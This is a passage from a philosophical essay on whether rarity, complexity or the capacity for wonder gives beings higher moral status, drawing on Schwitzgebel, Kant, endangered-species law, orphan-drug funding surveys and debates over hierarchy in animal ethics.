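A pessimist might hope for the sterile rock because nobody suffers there. Schwitzgebel concedes that suffering may well equal or outweigh pleasure across the universe, but he holds that flourishing lives can be good even if they contain more pain than pleasure. A reader of the 2021 post suggested that bad feelings may outweigh good ones across sentient life, and he replied that this need not give life a negative value overall. But he also accepts that enough suffering would make the observable universe worse than nothing. By the same reasoning, a planet of philosophers in constant agony might be worse than a rock.

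Schwitzgebel hopes for a realistic mixture that includes cruelty and treachery as well as heroism, rather than a paradise, since he thinks it is probably too much to expect one without the other. From far away, a planet with a dramatic history may seem better than a dull one, much as a tragedy may seem better than a pleasant play in which nothing happens. But the victims of the treachery have to live there, so a distant spectator's hopes are an unreliable guide to how anyone should treat the inhabitants.

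People who hope a planet has microbes may be hoping for what the microbes will become. If the planet's star were certain to boil away its oceans before anything larger could evolve, some of them would no longer care whether it had microbes. This doesn't matter much to the argument about wonder, because someone who thinks microbes are worthless can still hope that the planet has philosophers.

A more serious problem is that a planet with intelligent life has many good things that a coral reef lacks, so someone who prefers it may be thinking of love or music rather than wonder. Schwitzgebel responds by describing an intelligent species that has love, joy, art, sport and soaring architecture but never speculates about anything. He says it would "swim only in the shallows" and think only instrumentally. The second charge seems unfair, since someone who sings with friends because she loves singing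 is not using the song as a means to anything else. Many people would still think such a planet slightly better if its inhabitants also looked at the stars and wondered. But if they think it only slightly better, wonder is one good thing among many, not the main reason the inhabitants matter.

Schwitzgebel himself doesn't know whether he can honestly say that a planet with philosophy but no love would be better than one with love but no philosophy. If nothing is more valuable than philosophical wonder, the planet with philosophy should at least not be worse. He adds that human love is richer because people can reflect on it, resist it or commit themselves to it. That may be true of a marriage, but a two-year-old's love for her grandfather is valuable before she has reflected on it.

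He is more confident about pleasure. He would choose a planet of curious humans, full of doubt and wonder, over one of "ecstatic llamas whose simple desires are all fulfilled". He argues that few people devote their lives to pleasure, and that pleasure leaves us empty if we have no meaningful achievements or connections with others. This explains why a human might not want to live like the llamas, but it doesn't show that anything is missing from a llama's life. The humans also have friendship and achievement, so someone could prefer their planet without preferring wonder to pleasure. And even someone who would choose the humans could think that a broken leg is as bad for a llama as for a human in equal pain.

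### A liking for creatures like ourselves

Schwitzgebel admits that philosophers love philosophy, so his high rating of it is predictable. Everyone who shares his hope may be making a similar mistake. If whales could imagine distant planets, they might hope for deep oceans full of song. In *Working with and for Animals* (2018), Nussbaum rejects any approach that ranks forms of life by how closely they resemble human life. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, she says many other animals would win if people compared abilities without favouring the ones humans are good at. Dolphins, for example, can find mines buried in harbours, which Brennan says human sonar cannot do.

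One reply is that people don't value every feature that sets them apart. Humans seem to be the only living animals with chins, but nobody hopes that the distant planet's inhabitants have chins. Another reply is that the hope doesn't depend on the inhabitants looking or living like us. Many people would prefer tentacled creatures who wondered about time to creatures with human faces who never wondered about anything. Schwitzgebel writes that if we ever meet or design another philosophical species, "they will be our kin", however different they are in every other way.

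These replies show that the hope is not simply a liking for human bodies. People may still overvalue wonder because they are proud of being capable of it. As evidence that others share his hope, Schwitzgebel offers his expectation that his readers will agree, but people who choose to read an essay in praise of philosophy are hardly a neutral sample. This possible bias is a reason for caution, but it does not refute him, because people can also be proud of traits that are good, such as kindness.

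If the inhabitants' wonder is what matters, human beings have no special claim as humans. An alien or a machine that wondered would have the same claim, and one that wondered more deeply might have a stronger one. Schwitzgebel imagines telling bluebirds and kangaroos that they have no idea how much more amazing a species could be. A species that could understand what human beings never will might tell them the same thing. It would also be hard to know whether a machine had the capacity for wonder, since a short program can print "Why is there something rather than nothing?" a million times without wondering about it.

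Schwitzgebel's praise also returns to the wonder that a thing inspires in others. When he calls a planet amazing or awesome, he is describing how it strikes someone who thinks about it. The planet's philosophers are then, like the heron, objects of other people's wonder. But many things that inspire awe, such as hurricanes, have no moral status. Anyone who argues from awe to duties owed to the philosophers must also show that something matters to them.

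### Ability, activity or planet?

Schwitzgebel praises the human capacity to ask deep questions, the activity of asking them, and the planet where it happens. The capacity can exist without the activity. Suppose everyone on the distant planet is born able to wonder, but a gas in the air prevents them from ever doing so. This planet seems hardly better than one whose inhabitants lack the ability. If so, a planet is made better mostly by the wondering itself.

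But a person's status can't depend on how much she wonders. A retired man who lies awake thinking about the nature of time does more of it than a nurse who works double shifts and falls asleep on the bus. He may add more philosophy to the Earth, but it would be absurd to think he has a stronger claim to protection. If the two have equal status because they have the same ability, the ability must matter even when nobody uses it, and the thought experiment gives little support for that.

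Perhaps what matters is that the planet as a whole contains some wonder. In the 2021 post, Schwitzgebel writes that a world in which nobody ever asked such questions would be impoverished. This is plausible, but one village of people who asked them would be enough to prevent that impoverishment. With eight billion people who wonder, nearly anyone could die without making the planet noticeably less philosophical. Schwitzgebel ends the Aeon essay by calling people who philosophize the means by which the universe wakes to itself, which is close to Lightman's idea of matter that observes the universe. If people mattered for that reason, any other observer could replace them without loss.

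Someone could answer that every act of wondering counts, even if billions of people have asked the same question before. Schwitzgebel argues for something like this in *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, where he discusses whether a universe that repeated itself exactly would have any value. He imagines a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds and takes two minutes to swim around a ring-shaped pool. On every lap, the same reeds, stones and fellow goldfish are new and delightful to it. If someone stopped the fish and explained this, it would still want to see what was around the next bend. Schwitzgebel concludes that repetition may reduce the value of an experience but does not destroy it.

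A child who asks where the sky ends is like the goldfish, since the question is new to her. But the argument works because stopping the goldfish would deprive it of experiences it enjoys. The goldfish does no philosophy, and the argument would apply equally to a fish that simply liked swimming in circles. Repetition therefore doesn't make the child's wonder worthless because the wonder is good for her, as are many pleasures that have nothing to do with wonder.

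### People who do not wonder

Any account that bases moral status on a mental capacity has trouble with human beings who lack it. If the capacity is wonder, babies are the easiest case for a defender to answer. Schwitzgebel thinks that everyone is a philosopher sometimes, "by age three or four at the latest", so a defender can say that a baby matters because she will soon begin to wonder. This reply works for most babies, but it fails for a baby with an incurable illness who will die before her second birthday. Her parents and doctors owe her as much care as they would owe any other child, although she will never ask a question about the universe.

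Adults who never wonder raise a different problem. Suppose Doug thinks about football and his van, and considers philosophy a waste of time. A defender can point out that Doug probably asked "Why?" endlessly as a small child and could do so again. He may also wonder more than he admits, perhaps when he lies awake after a funeral. This is enough to give him the capacity. But if Doug really hasn't wondered about anything for forty years, he adds none of the activity that was supposed to make the distant planet better.

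Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to ask an open question. Schwitzgebel can reply that he never makes wonder the only source of value. In *Diversity, Disability, Death, and the Dao* (2025), published ten days after the Aeon essay, he says that everything is valuable, life especially. He also describes how the ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi celebrated people with folded-up bodies or missing feet as examples of life's wondrous diversity rather than seeing them as deficient.

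This is a generous way to think about disability, and it doesn't require people to be capable of wonder. But it makes disabled people valuable partly as objects of wonder. A woman with a severe disability should not have to be remarkable to have a claim to good care, and her claim would be no weaker if her disability were very common. Schwitzgebel also says that the most valuable forms of life include those that thrive intellectually, so the woman might still count as less valuable than other people.

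Nussbaum replies more directly in *They can think, feel pain, love. Isn't it time animals had rights?*, an extract from her book. She points out that people with lifelong cognitive disabilities count in law and can bring a claim with the help of an advocate. In her view, each of them has a life that other people can wrongfully thwart. This protects the woman for her own sake, but on the basis of striving and sentience instead of wonder.

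A defender of wonder as a basis for special moral status could drop the requirement to ask questions. A man who has never spoken may gaze at sunlight on a wall with obvious delight, and perhaps this kind of response is enough. This would include many more people, and might include some other animals, but it would still exclude anyone whose disability prevented even that response.

### Chimpanzees at the waterfall

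The best-known evidence of something like awe in animals comes from Gombe in Tanzania, where the primatologist Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees. When some of them reach a waterfall, they sway from foot to foot, throw rocks, and swing out into the spray on vines. The film-maker Bill Wallauer wrote for the Jane Goodall Institute (2017) that a male called Freud gave some of the most fascinating performances he recorded. According to Nautilus, the displays happen several times a year and have no obvious use. Chimpanzees often perform them alone, so they are harder to explain as showing off. They are also risky, since chimpanzees can't swim and normally avoid running water.

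In her MasterClass course, Goodall described how a chimpanzee sometimes sits on a rock after a display and watches the water. She imagined that, if he had words, he might ask what this stuff is that is always coming and going, but always here. She thought the displays were "perhaps triggered by feelings of awe and wonder". She argued that chimpanzees have brains like ours and emotions like happiness and fear, so they might also be amazed by things outside themselves.

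But the question about the water is Goodall's. In the Jane Goodall Institute's *Chimpanzees, Culture and Spirituality*, she says chimpanzees are as spiritual as humans but cannot analyse their spirituality or talk about it. If she is right, they can be struck by the world but may not be able to ask open questions about it. They would then have only part of the capacity for wonder, and Schwitzgebel could still say that humans are the only species on Earth known to have all of it.

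The displays may not express awe. Chimpanzees also charge about on two legs, beat on tree trunks, throw rocks and scream when there is no waterfall nearby. *The Evolved Psychology of Psychedelic Set and Setting* describes these performances as a way of reuniting a scattered group, because the others can follow the noise. *Can Chimpanzee Biology Highlight Human Origin and Evolution?* interprets the waterfall dances themselves, along with dances in rain and near fire, as customs that unify the group. These explanations don't fit the solitary displays very well, but a lone chimpanzee might be reacting to the roar of the water with the same excitement that a rival or a thunderstorm would produce.

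Animals can move rhythmically for reasons other than awe. *Rhythmic displays of female gibbons offer insight into the origin of dance* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2016) reports 357 dances by four wild female gibbons during 3,000 hours of observation in China. The females danced to invite mating and to strengthen their bond with the group's only adult male. Similar records of when chimpanzees display at waterfalls, and who is watching, could help test the social explanations. Playing a recording of a waterfall in dry forest would show whether the noise alone is enough to prompt a display.

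In 2016, a team of 80 scientists reported that chimpanzees at four sites in West Africa store stones and repeatedly throw them at particular trees. Barbara King, who writes about animal behaviour, recalls that a popular article by one of the scientists made headlines around the world. The more cautious scientific paper, *Chimpanzee accumulative stone throwing*, noted two similarities to human ritual, the piles of stones at special places and the repeated patterns of movement, but added that researchers have no agreed definition of ritual. Even a genuine ritual would be weak evidence of wonder, since people can perform rituals out of habit.

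Better evidence might one day settle what chimpanzees feel at waterfalls. If they feel awe, people would have a further reason to protect the places where they feel it, but most of what people owe them would change little. If a poacher's snare had closed on the hand of the chimpanzee Freud, it would have hurt him just as much whether the waterfall filled him with awe or only excited him with its noise.

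## From special value to special privileges

Even if human beings are precious because they are rare, complex or able to wonder, Step 3 of the argument, which says that moral agents owe special privileges to especially valuable beings, could still be false. The *Mona Lisa* is one of the most precious objects in the world, and guards protect it day and night, but hardly anyone thinks we owe the painting anything.

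### Guarding a painting

A vandal who slashed the *Mona Lisa* would wrong the French public and everyone hoping to see it, but he wouldn't wrong the painting. *Moral Status* goes further and holds that destroying a beautiful painting is wrong because it wrongs people with a legitimate claim to it. Suppose a plague has killed everyone except one dying man, who burns the *Mona Lisa* for fun. He has nobody left to wrong, but many people would still think he acted badly, and Dworkin's account of the sacred would explain why. If they are right, people can have a duty concerning the painting that they owe to no one, though this would not give the painting a claim of its own.

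DeGrazia and Millum mention a broader definition of moral status that could include sacred objects such as shrines and idols. They doubt that these objects matter in themselves, because cultures disagree so much about what is sacred. They think a tourist should behave respectfully at a shrine for the sake of the people who worship there. Cultural disagreement is weak evidence, since cultures have also disagreed about whether slavery is wrong. But it is hard to see what the tourist could owe to the shrine itself, which loses nothing if he is rude to it.

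Protecting a being as if it were a valuable object can also conflict with what we owe it. The *Mona Lisa* might be safest in a dark, airtight vault. Sealing it there for a thousand years would disappoint visitors but would be no hardship for the painting. Sealing a woman in a comfortable vault to keep her from harm would be monstrous, however precious she was. If her captors cared only about preserving something precious, valuing her more highly would give them more reason to keep her locked in.

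Special value can therefore justify guarding something, and perhaps rescuing it before other things. It cannot by itself justify deferring to a being's wishes, which is the privilege Aaronson most wanted AIs to grant humans. A collector may adore his paintings, for example, but they have no wishes for him to defer to.

### Can anyone wrong a species?

DeGrazia and Millum hold that nobody can wrong a species or a painting, because only sentient beings have interests. Some environmental philosophers think this definition of interests is too narrow. Lawrence Johnson, for example, argued in 1991 that species have moral status. A defender of this kind of view could argue that drought is bad for an oak, although the oak feels nothing. Lack of oil is bad for a car only because people want the car to run, whereas the oak grows and repairs itself whatever anyone wants. A species also keeps itself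 going, by replacing its members over thousands of generations, so perhaps extinction is bad for the species in the way drought is bad for the oak.

Unlike the car, the oak has a way of working that nobody gave it. But this may not be enough to explain why anyone should help the oak for its own sake, since the same is true of the smallpox virus.

It is even harder to say what is good for a species. If a species does well when it has many members, the domestic chicken has done very well, and farmers who keep hens in tiny cages have helped it. If a species does well only when its members do, it seems to have no interests beyond theirs. A defender could propose a standard in between, such as having a healthy population that is able to evolve. But healthy populations often depend on predators and disease, which are terrible for many of the animals in them.

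Even if people could wrong a species, this would not give its members special privileges. A duty to the Javan rhino species would not be owed to Tukul, and might require keeping him in the concrete enclosure where he breeds. A group's importance need not pass to each member, as Kahane accepts for humanity.

### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of what persons have and precious objects lack. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent.

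Kant distinguished dignity from two kinds of price. Skill and hard work have a market price because they meet people's needs. Wit and a lively imagination have a "fancy price" because people enjoy them even when they need nothing. Only morality, and human beings insofar as they are capable of it, have dignity. A person can recognize moral laws and act on them, so others must never treat her merely as a means to what they want.

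In Kant's distinction between price and dignity, rarity bears on price. When a new mine opens, diamonds become cheaper, and when a printer destroys half of an edition, the remaining copies usually become more expensive. Even a unique thing can have a price. The British Guiana 1¢ Magenta is a stamp with no duplicate, but several owners have sold it. Money can be its equivalent in Kant's sense because an equivalent doesn't have to resemble the thing it replaces.

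Bradford's example of irreplaceable works of art is a harder case, since no new painting could make up for the loss of a Monet. But she allows that people may give up an irreplaceable thing for a greater good. A museum could reasonably let a minor Monet burn if its staff needed the time to save a much larger collection. A doctor, however, may not kill one patient to save many others. So a thing can be irreplaceable and still lack the protection from trade-offs that dignity, in Kant's sense, gives to persons.

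If more complexity always makes a thing more valuable, then complexity also gives it a price rather than dignity. Suppose that one brain has a complexity of 100 and two others have 60 each. Unless something besides complexity counts, the two together are worth more than the one, and anyone who could save them by destroying it should do so. A defender could say that every being above a certain level of complexity has dignity, but would then have to explain what changes at that level. If the answer is that beings become able to reason about right and wrong, then their dignity comes from that ability, and complexity only makes the ability possible.

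The capacity for wonder is closer to what Kant had in mind, because a being that asks why the world exists can probably also ask what it ought to do. But wondering and moral reasoning are different abilities. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant described his awe at the starry sky and at the moral law. He thought the sight of countless worlds destroyed his importance as an animal, but the moral law within him raised his worth. On this view, a woman who keeps her promises and never looks up at the stars has just as much dignity as an astronomer.

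Kant's account also has a serious problem, because babies cannot act on moral laws. He also thought that cruelty to animals was wrong mainly because it makes people crueller to one another, which is the wrong explanation of why it was wrong to beat the bird to death in secret. One can accept that some beings are not for sale or exchange without accepting his explanation.

### The fish and the dam

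Rarity already brings legal privileges in some places, and the snail darter is a famous American example. In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. In 1973 the biologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter there, a fish about three inches long. Four months later, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not put the survival of an endangered species at risk. The dam would flood the only stretch of river where anyone had found the fish.

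The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court when the dam was almost finished and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), six of the nine justices ruled that the Authority could not complete the dam. A 1966 law had told agencies to protect threatened species only as far as was practicable and consistent with the agencies' main purposes. Congress left those limits out of the 1973 law, and the majority concluded that it wanted to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". They refused to weigh the fish against the money because Congress regarded the value of endangered species as "incalculable".

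This sounds like Kant's dignity, but the reasons behind it were different. The word came from a congressional report, which described species as potential resources that might hold cures for cancer or answers to questions nobody had yet asked. Its example was a chemical involved in ovulation, which scientists had first found in a common plant and then learned to make. The report called caution about losing species a matter of "sheer self-interest". A thing may still have a price, high or low, when nobody can calculate it. The report therefore gave people a reason to preserve species, but not a duty to the species themselves.

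The protection depended on whether a species was in danger of extinction, not on how rare it was. The law protected the estimated 10,000 to 15,000 snail darters as strictly as it would have protected a species with twenty members. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that even trained biologists often find it hard to tell one species of darter from another, and that they were naming about one new darter species a year. The fate of a $100 million dam could therefore depend on whether a biologist classified two kinds of small fish as separate species.

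Once a species was on the list, no expense could override its protection. But Congress had excluded insect pests that posed an overwhelming risk to people. It also intended the special measures to end when a species had recovered, whereas a person's right not to be killed does not lapse when the population grows.

Even this limited form of absolute protection lasted less than five months. According to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption*, Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the law. People soon called it the God Squad because it could allow a species to die out. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, whose expected yearly costs exceeded its benefits. In 1979 Congress approved the dam anyway through a clause in a spending bill.

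The committee has rarely met since. On 31 March 2026 it voted to exempt all oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico (Nilsen, *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, CNN, 2026). Only about 50 Rice's whales exist, all of them in the Gulf, where ships can strike them and noise from seismic surveys can interfere with their navigation. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth had asked for the exemption on grounds of national security. The committee's members said that this obliged them to agree, according to Reuters' *Gulf Drillers Win Exemption From Species Law* (2026).

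A federal court has since dismissed three challenges by environmental groups, ruling that only appeals courts can review the exemption. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) explains that in the remaining case, due for argument in January 2027, the oil and gas industry is disputing whether the committee may attach conditions to an exemption. The government has also proposed rules that would make it easier to consider economic costs when deciding whether and how to protect a species, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026).

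So a law that once stopped a dam for thousands of fish now allows drilling around fifty whales. This is backwards if rarer animals have stronger claims. But a whale injured by a ship would suffer just as much if there were fifty thousand others. The same may be true of fish. DeGrazia and Millum cite evidence that fish behave as if in pain when a harsh chemical touches their lips, and that they show less of this behavior after a dose of morphine. If snail darters can feel pain, people owe it to each of them not to hurt it needlessly, and they owe the same to every fish of the roughly 130 other darter species.

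### Paying more to treat rare diseases

Health services face a similar question about people. Orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, are often extremely expensive because companies must recover their costs from very few patients. In the mid-2000s, one drug for a rare inherited disorder cost £311,000 per patient per year in the United Kingdom. The health service normally judged a drug by how much it improved health for its price. Most drugs for the rarest diseases failed this test, but some people wanted the service to pay for them anyway.

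The economists McCabe, Claxton and Tsuchiya (2005), in *Orphan drugs and the NHS*, argued that it should not. They imagine two diseases, J and K, which are equally bad and equally treatable. J affects one person in 10,000 and K one in 1,000. At first it seems unfair to leave patients with J untreated just because their disease is rare. But suppose that treating J costs £1,000 per patient, treating K costs £100, and the budget is £1,000. The choice is then

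1 patient with J, or 10 patients with K

Choosing the patient with J over someone with K means treating the first patient's health as ten times as important as the second's. McCabe and colleagues ask why anyone's health should count for less because their disease is common.

They also consider other reasons for special treatment. Many rare diseases are severe, and many have no other treatment. But this is also true of some common diseases, so these reasons would justify helping everyone in that position. Drug companies may need encouragement to develop new medicines, but governments can provide it through research grants and tax relief. This reason isn't limited to rare diseases either.

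McCabe and colleagues expected genetics to divide common diseases into many rare ones. Like the reclassified antelope, the patients would become rarer without changing, and it would be odd if this gave them all higher priority.

The philosopher Mark Sheehan replied in a letter, also called *Orphan drugs and the NHS* (Sheehan, 2005). He agreed that nobody should value rarity, since it makes no difference to patients whether their disease is rare. But he thought that fairness requires more than getting the most health for the money. Someone might hold, for example, that the patient with J has as strong a claim as any one patient with K, and shouldn't lose every time because her drug is expensive. A health service could meet this reasonable worry by setting aside some money for costly treatments. But it would have to offer the same money to a patient with a common disease who needed an unusually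 expensive drug. If J were cheap to treat and K expensive, the same reasoning would support funding treatment for the patients with K.

### What the public thinks

McCabe and colleagues' argument would matter less to a democratic health service if the public wanted to favour rare diseases. To find out whether it does, Desser, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *Societal views on orphan drugs*, surveyed a random sample of 1,547 Norwegians aged 40 to 67. Respondents chose between funding treatment for a rare disease and for a common one, and said how they would divide a budget between the two if there was not enough money for everyone. The researchers described the two diseases identically except for how many people had them (Desser and Kristiansen, 2010, *ORPHAN DRUGS*).

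When both treatments cost the same, most people had no preference, and those who did were more likely to favour the common disease. When the rare disease cost four times as much to treat, support for the common disease rose sharply:

| Cost of treating the rare disease | Favoured the rare disease | Favoured the common disease | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 11.2% | about a quarter | 64.9% |
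| four times as much | 7.4% | 45.3% | 47.3% |

In general terms, the same people strongly supported the rights of patients with rare diseases. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.5 to the statement that such patients should have a right to treatment even if it is more expensive, and 3.9 to the statement that resources should produce the greatest possible health benefits. These principles conflict when money is short, and people may not notice until they are asked to choose.

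The exact percentages deserve some caution. *Eliciting Preferences for Prioritizing Treatment of Rare Diseases* (Desser, Olsen and Grepperud, 2013) reports a later experiment with 2,137 Norwegians, which varied how much treatment other patients would lose if the rare disease received funding. The size of this loss ought to matter a great deal, but it changed the answers very little, while the visual layout of the question, which should not matter at all, changed them considerably.

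British respondents were more willing to favour rare diseases. *Societal Preferences for Funding Orphan Drugs in the United Kingdom*, by Bourke, Plumpton and Hughes, reports a survey of 3,950 adults. When a rare and a common disease cost the same to treat, 54% would divide the money equally, 32% favoured the rare disease and 14% the common one. When the rare disease cost ten times as much to treat, 23% still favoured it. But in a second exercise, when respondents compared treatments that differed in several ways, they tended to favour the common disease. Bourke and colleagues concluded that the public does not regard rarity as a sufficient reason for extra funding.

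The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a Dutch experiment reported in *Societal preferences for granting orphan drugs special status in reimbursement decisions* (2024). In it, 1,172 adults made ten choices about drugs that were too expensive by the usual standard. Each time, they learned that the health system would not pay for a similar drug for a common disease, and decided whether it should pay for the orphan drug. Of the participants, 36.4% said yes every time and 17.3% said no every time.

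The most common reason for always saying yes was that everyone is entitled to a healthy life and good health care. This is an odd reason for favouring rare diseases, because it applies equally to the patients whose drug the system had just refused. Many respondents may simply have wanted to help whoever they could. Saying yes was also easier here than in the Norwegian question, because it did not take treatment away from any particular group. Those who always said no mostly thought special treatment was unfair to people with common diseases.

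When people weigh rarity against other considerations, it usually matters less. Chan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The relative importance of severity and rarity criteria in health resource allocation*, reviewed 40 studies in which patients, officials, doctors and others gave explicit weights to different reasons for funding treatment. Severity received more weight than rarity in 21 of the 25 cases that included both. In a Swiss survey with 375 usable responses, Germani, Spitale and colleagues, in *Healthcare resource allocation for rare diseases*, found that people would fund treatment in 91% of cases involving common diseases and 83% of those involving the rarest. The treatment's effect made a much larger difference, as people would fund it in 87% of cases if it allowed a return to everyday life but in only 51% if it brought no improvement. The cases differed in several ways, so these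 figures do not isolate the effect of rarity.

Most of the Norwegians surveyed saw no reason to prefer either of two patients who differed only in how many others shared their disease. This undermines the claim that nearly everyone already gives extra weight to rare people, as many seem to do with rare animals. Surveys cannot settle what patients are owed, though, since the majority could be wrong.

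### The last speaker

A person can also be rare because of what she knows. Suppose a flood has trapped two women on separate roofs, and a rescuer has time to reach only one. Ines is the last fluent speaker of her language. Carol speaks English, as more than a billion other people do. Both are sixty and healthy, both have families who love them, and the rescuer knows neither.

There are excellent reasons to preserve Ines's language. Linguists could learn from its grammar, and her grandchildren may want to speak it. It may contain stories and jokes that nobody can translate. James would add that her way of experiencing the world may disappear with her. If the rescuer could save the language by working through the night or giving up a month's pay, she might well have good reason to do it.

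But these reasons concern the language and the people who care about it. Ines herself has a claim to be rescued because she will drown if nobody comes, and Carol has the same claim. Suppose that Ines has already spent ten years with linguists, who have recorded thousands of hours of speech and produced a full dictionary and grammar. Much less of the language would be lost with her, but her claim to the boat would be just as strong. It would not weaken either if a cousin who spoke the language turned up alive in another town.

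Now suppose that Ines is safe and the recordings are on the roof in a waterproof case. There are no other copies, and Ines has a condition that will soon destroy her memory. If the rescuer has to choose between Carol and the case, the rescuer should obviously save Carol. The language may be extremely valuable, but nobody may let a woman drown to save a record of it.

Some people would accept all this and still let the language break the tie when both women are in danger. They might say that the two claims are equal, so the rescuer may as well choose the outcome that also saves a language. Others would toss a coin to give each woman an even chance. The coin seems fairer, since Carol could reasonably ask why her chance of survival should fall from a half to nothing because many other people speak her language. But even someone who would let the language decide need not think that Ines has higher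 moral status. The rescuer would be choosing Ines partly for the benefit of linguists and grandchildren, as a rescuer might choose a doctor who could treat the other survivors.

If the language gave Ines a much stronger claim, rather than just breaking ties, the rescuer might have to save her instead of ten English speakers on the next roof. This is the same choice as the one between J and K, but with lives instead of treatments. The ten could ask why each of their lives should count for so little because their language is common.

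Ines may have a different kind of special claim. Suppose that so few people learned the language because her government once punished children for speaking it at school. The government would then owe her and her community a remedy, perhaps by paying for teachers and recordings. This resembles Schurink's view that people have stronger duties to some animals that unjust treatment has made rare. But the government's duty comes from the injustice, and it gives the government no right to sacrifice Carol's life to fulfil it.

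If the rescuer reaches Ines, the linguists will probably want to see her soon afterwards. They can explain how much the language matters and offer to pay for her time. But she may prefer to spend her remaining years gardening, and then they will have to leave without recording the verbs.

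## Degrees of status and the equality of persons

Ines and Carol had equal claims to the boat, although one of them may well have had a more complex brain or asked deeper questions about the universe. Rarity, complexity and the capacity for wonder all come in degrees. If one of these properties gives people their moral status, people who have more of it would seem to have a higher status, and few people who believe in human equality could accept that.

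The inference can fail, because a property that comes in degrees can be the basis for a status that does not. Candidates get different marks in a driving test, for example, but everyone who passes gets the same licence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "threshold conception" for the view that moral status works this way. On a scalar conception, status keeps rising with the property it is based on. If that property were intelligence, a brilliant woman would have a stronger right not to be killed than her less intelligent sister.

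Differences in status can take two forms, which *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) calls weight-based and content-based. If the difference is weight-based, a dog and a person have the same kinds of protection, but the person's protections count for more. If it is content-based, the person has some protections that the dog lacks, such as a right not to be operated on without her consent.

### Equal consideration and hierarchy

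Peter Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a mouse and a man are in the same pain, neither pain matters more. Tom Regan reached a similar conclusion about rights, arguing that every subject-of-a-life, a being with capacities such as belief, desire, memory and a sense of the future, has equal inherent value. But Singer, as a utilitarian, could allow an experiment that hurt one animal or human being if it prevented enough suffering elsewhere, while Regan would forbid it as a violation of rights. Neither view requires people to treat animals and human beings identically, since their interests differ. A mouse, for example, has no interest in learning to read.

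Shelly Kagan, who used Lincoln's pen to argue that final value can be extrinsic, calls such views unitarianism because they recognize only one moral status. He rejects them in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). His overview of the book, *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* (2018), gives an argument with roughly these steps:

1. The features that make beings matter morally come in degrees.
2. Unless something special prevents it, a being that has more of these features counts for more.
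3. People have more of them than animals do, and some animals have more than others.

So unless something special prevents it, people have a higher status than animals, and some animals have a higher status than others. Kagan still calls the way people treat animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and he does not mean this ranking to excuse factory farms.

Singer would object to step 2. A person's more developed mind already explains why she loses more by dying than a mouse does. Giving her loss extra weight because her mind is more developed seems to count the same fact twice. Kagan could answer that one fact can matter in two ways, but he would then need a reason to think this one does.

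One of Kagan's reasons, which Crummett sets out, concerns inequality. Suppose a person's life contains 100 units of well-being and a mouse's contains 1. If the two have the same status, anyone who thinks inequality is bad should find this gap appalling and heavily favour mice over human beings. Kagan finds that absurd. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) denies that equal status would demand too much, and there are at least two ways to resist the argument. Utilitarians count only total well-being, however it is distributed. And even someone who objects to the inequality can do little to reduce it, since nothing anyone does could give a mouse a life as rich as a human one.

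Sencerz, in *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals*, describes three men and a dog who survive a shipwreck, but whose boat can carry only three of them. Sencerz thinks the dog should go overboard and that Regan's view has trouble explaining why. But the dog also has less to lose, like the cat in the burning house, so someone who believed in equal status could also agree that it should go overboard. Sencerz builds on a rule from the philosopher Donald VanDeVeer, which considers both how basic an interest is and how developed the being's mind is. Under this rule, builders may destroy an ant colony to make room for a hospital, but nobody may kill a wildebeest to make a fly swatter from its tail.

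### The same pain in a mouse and a person

To separate status from loss, imagine two beings that face exactly the same harm. A mouse and a woman called Petra each have an hour of equally intense pain, which will have no later effects on either of them. Let the pain be worth −10 to each. If similar interests count equally, relieving either pain does 10 units of good. A hierarchical view can multiply this figure by the sufferer's status. With a multiplier of 1 for Petra and 0.1 for a mouse, relieving her pain still does 10 units of good, but relieving the mouse's does only

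0.1 × 10 = 1

Now suppose that the only dose of painkiller is enough for either Petra or a group of mice. The good it would do is:

| Who gets the dose | Without a multiplier | With a multiplier of 0.1 for mice |
|---|---|---|
| Petra | 10 | 10 |
| 3 mice | 30 | 3 |
| 20 mice | 200 | 20 |

Without the multiplier, three mice come before Petra. With it, she comes before three mice but not before twenty.

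The 0.1 is invented, and Kagan's argument does not determine the right figure. If the mouse's pain were milder than Petra's, one would have to lower the −10 before applying the multiplier. When people say that a mouse's pain matters less, they often mean that it is milder, and Singer would accept that adjustment.

Beings with any multiplier above zero can outweigh people if there are enough of them. If ants could feel this pain and had a multiplier of one-millionth, eleven million ants would outweigh ten people. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses the possibility that insects, if sentient, might together matter enough to outweigh human interests. A higher weight therefore does not give persons the protection against trade-offs that Kant's dignity does.

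### Whose pain is it?

Jeff McMahan accepts that some beings have a higher moral status than others, but he is unsure how much this affects the importance of their pain. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) recalls having kidney stones and feeling pain so extreme that it crowded out all thought. A dog or a chimpanzee could probably feel something almost identical. If a stranger could help only one of them, McMahan thinks the stranger should help him. If the stranger instead tossed a coin and the animal won, McMahan could complain that one person should be partial to another, or that the pain interfered with more in his life than in the animal's. He doubts that he could honestly complain that his higher status had entitled him to the help.

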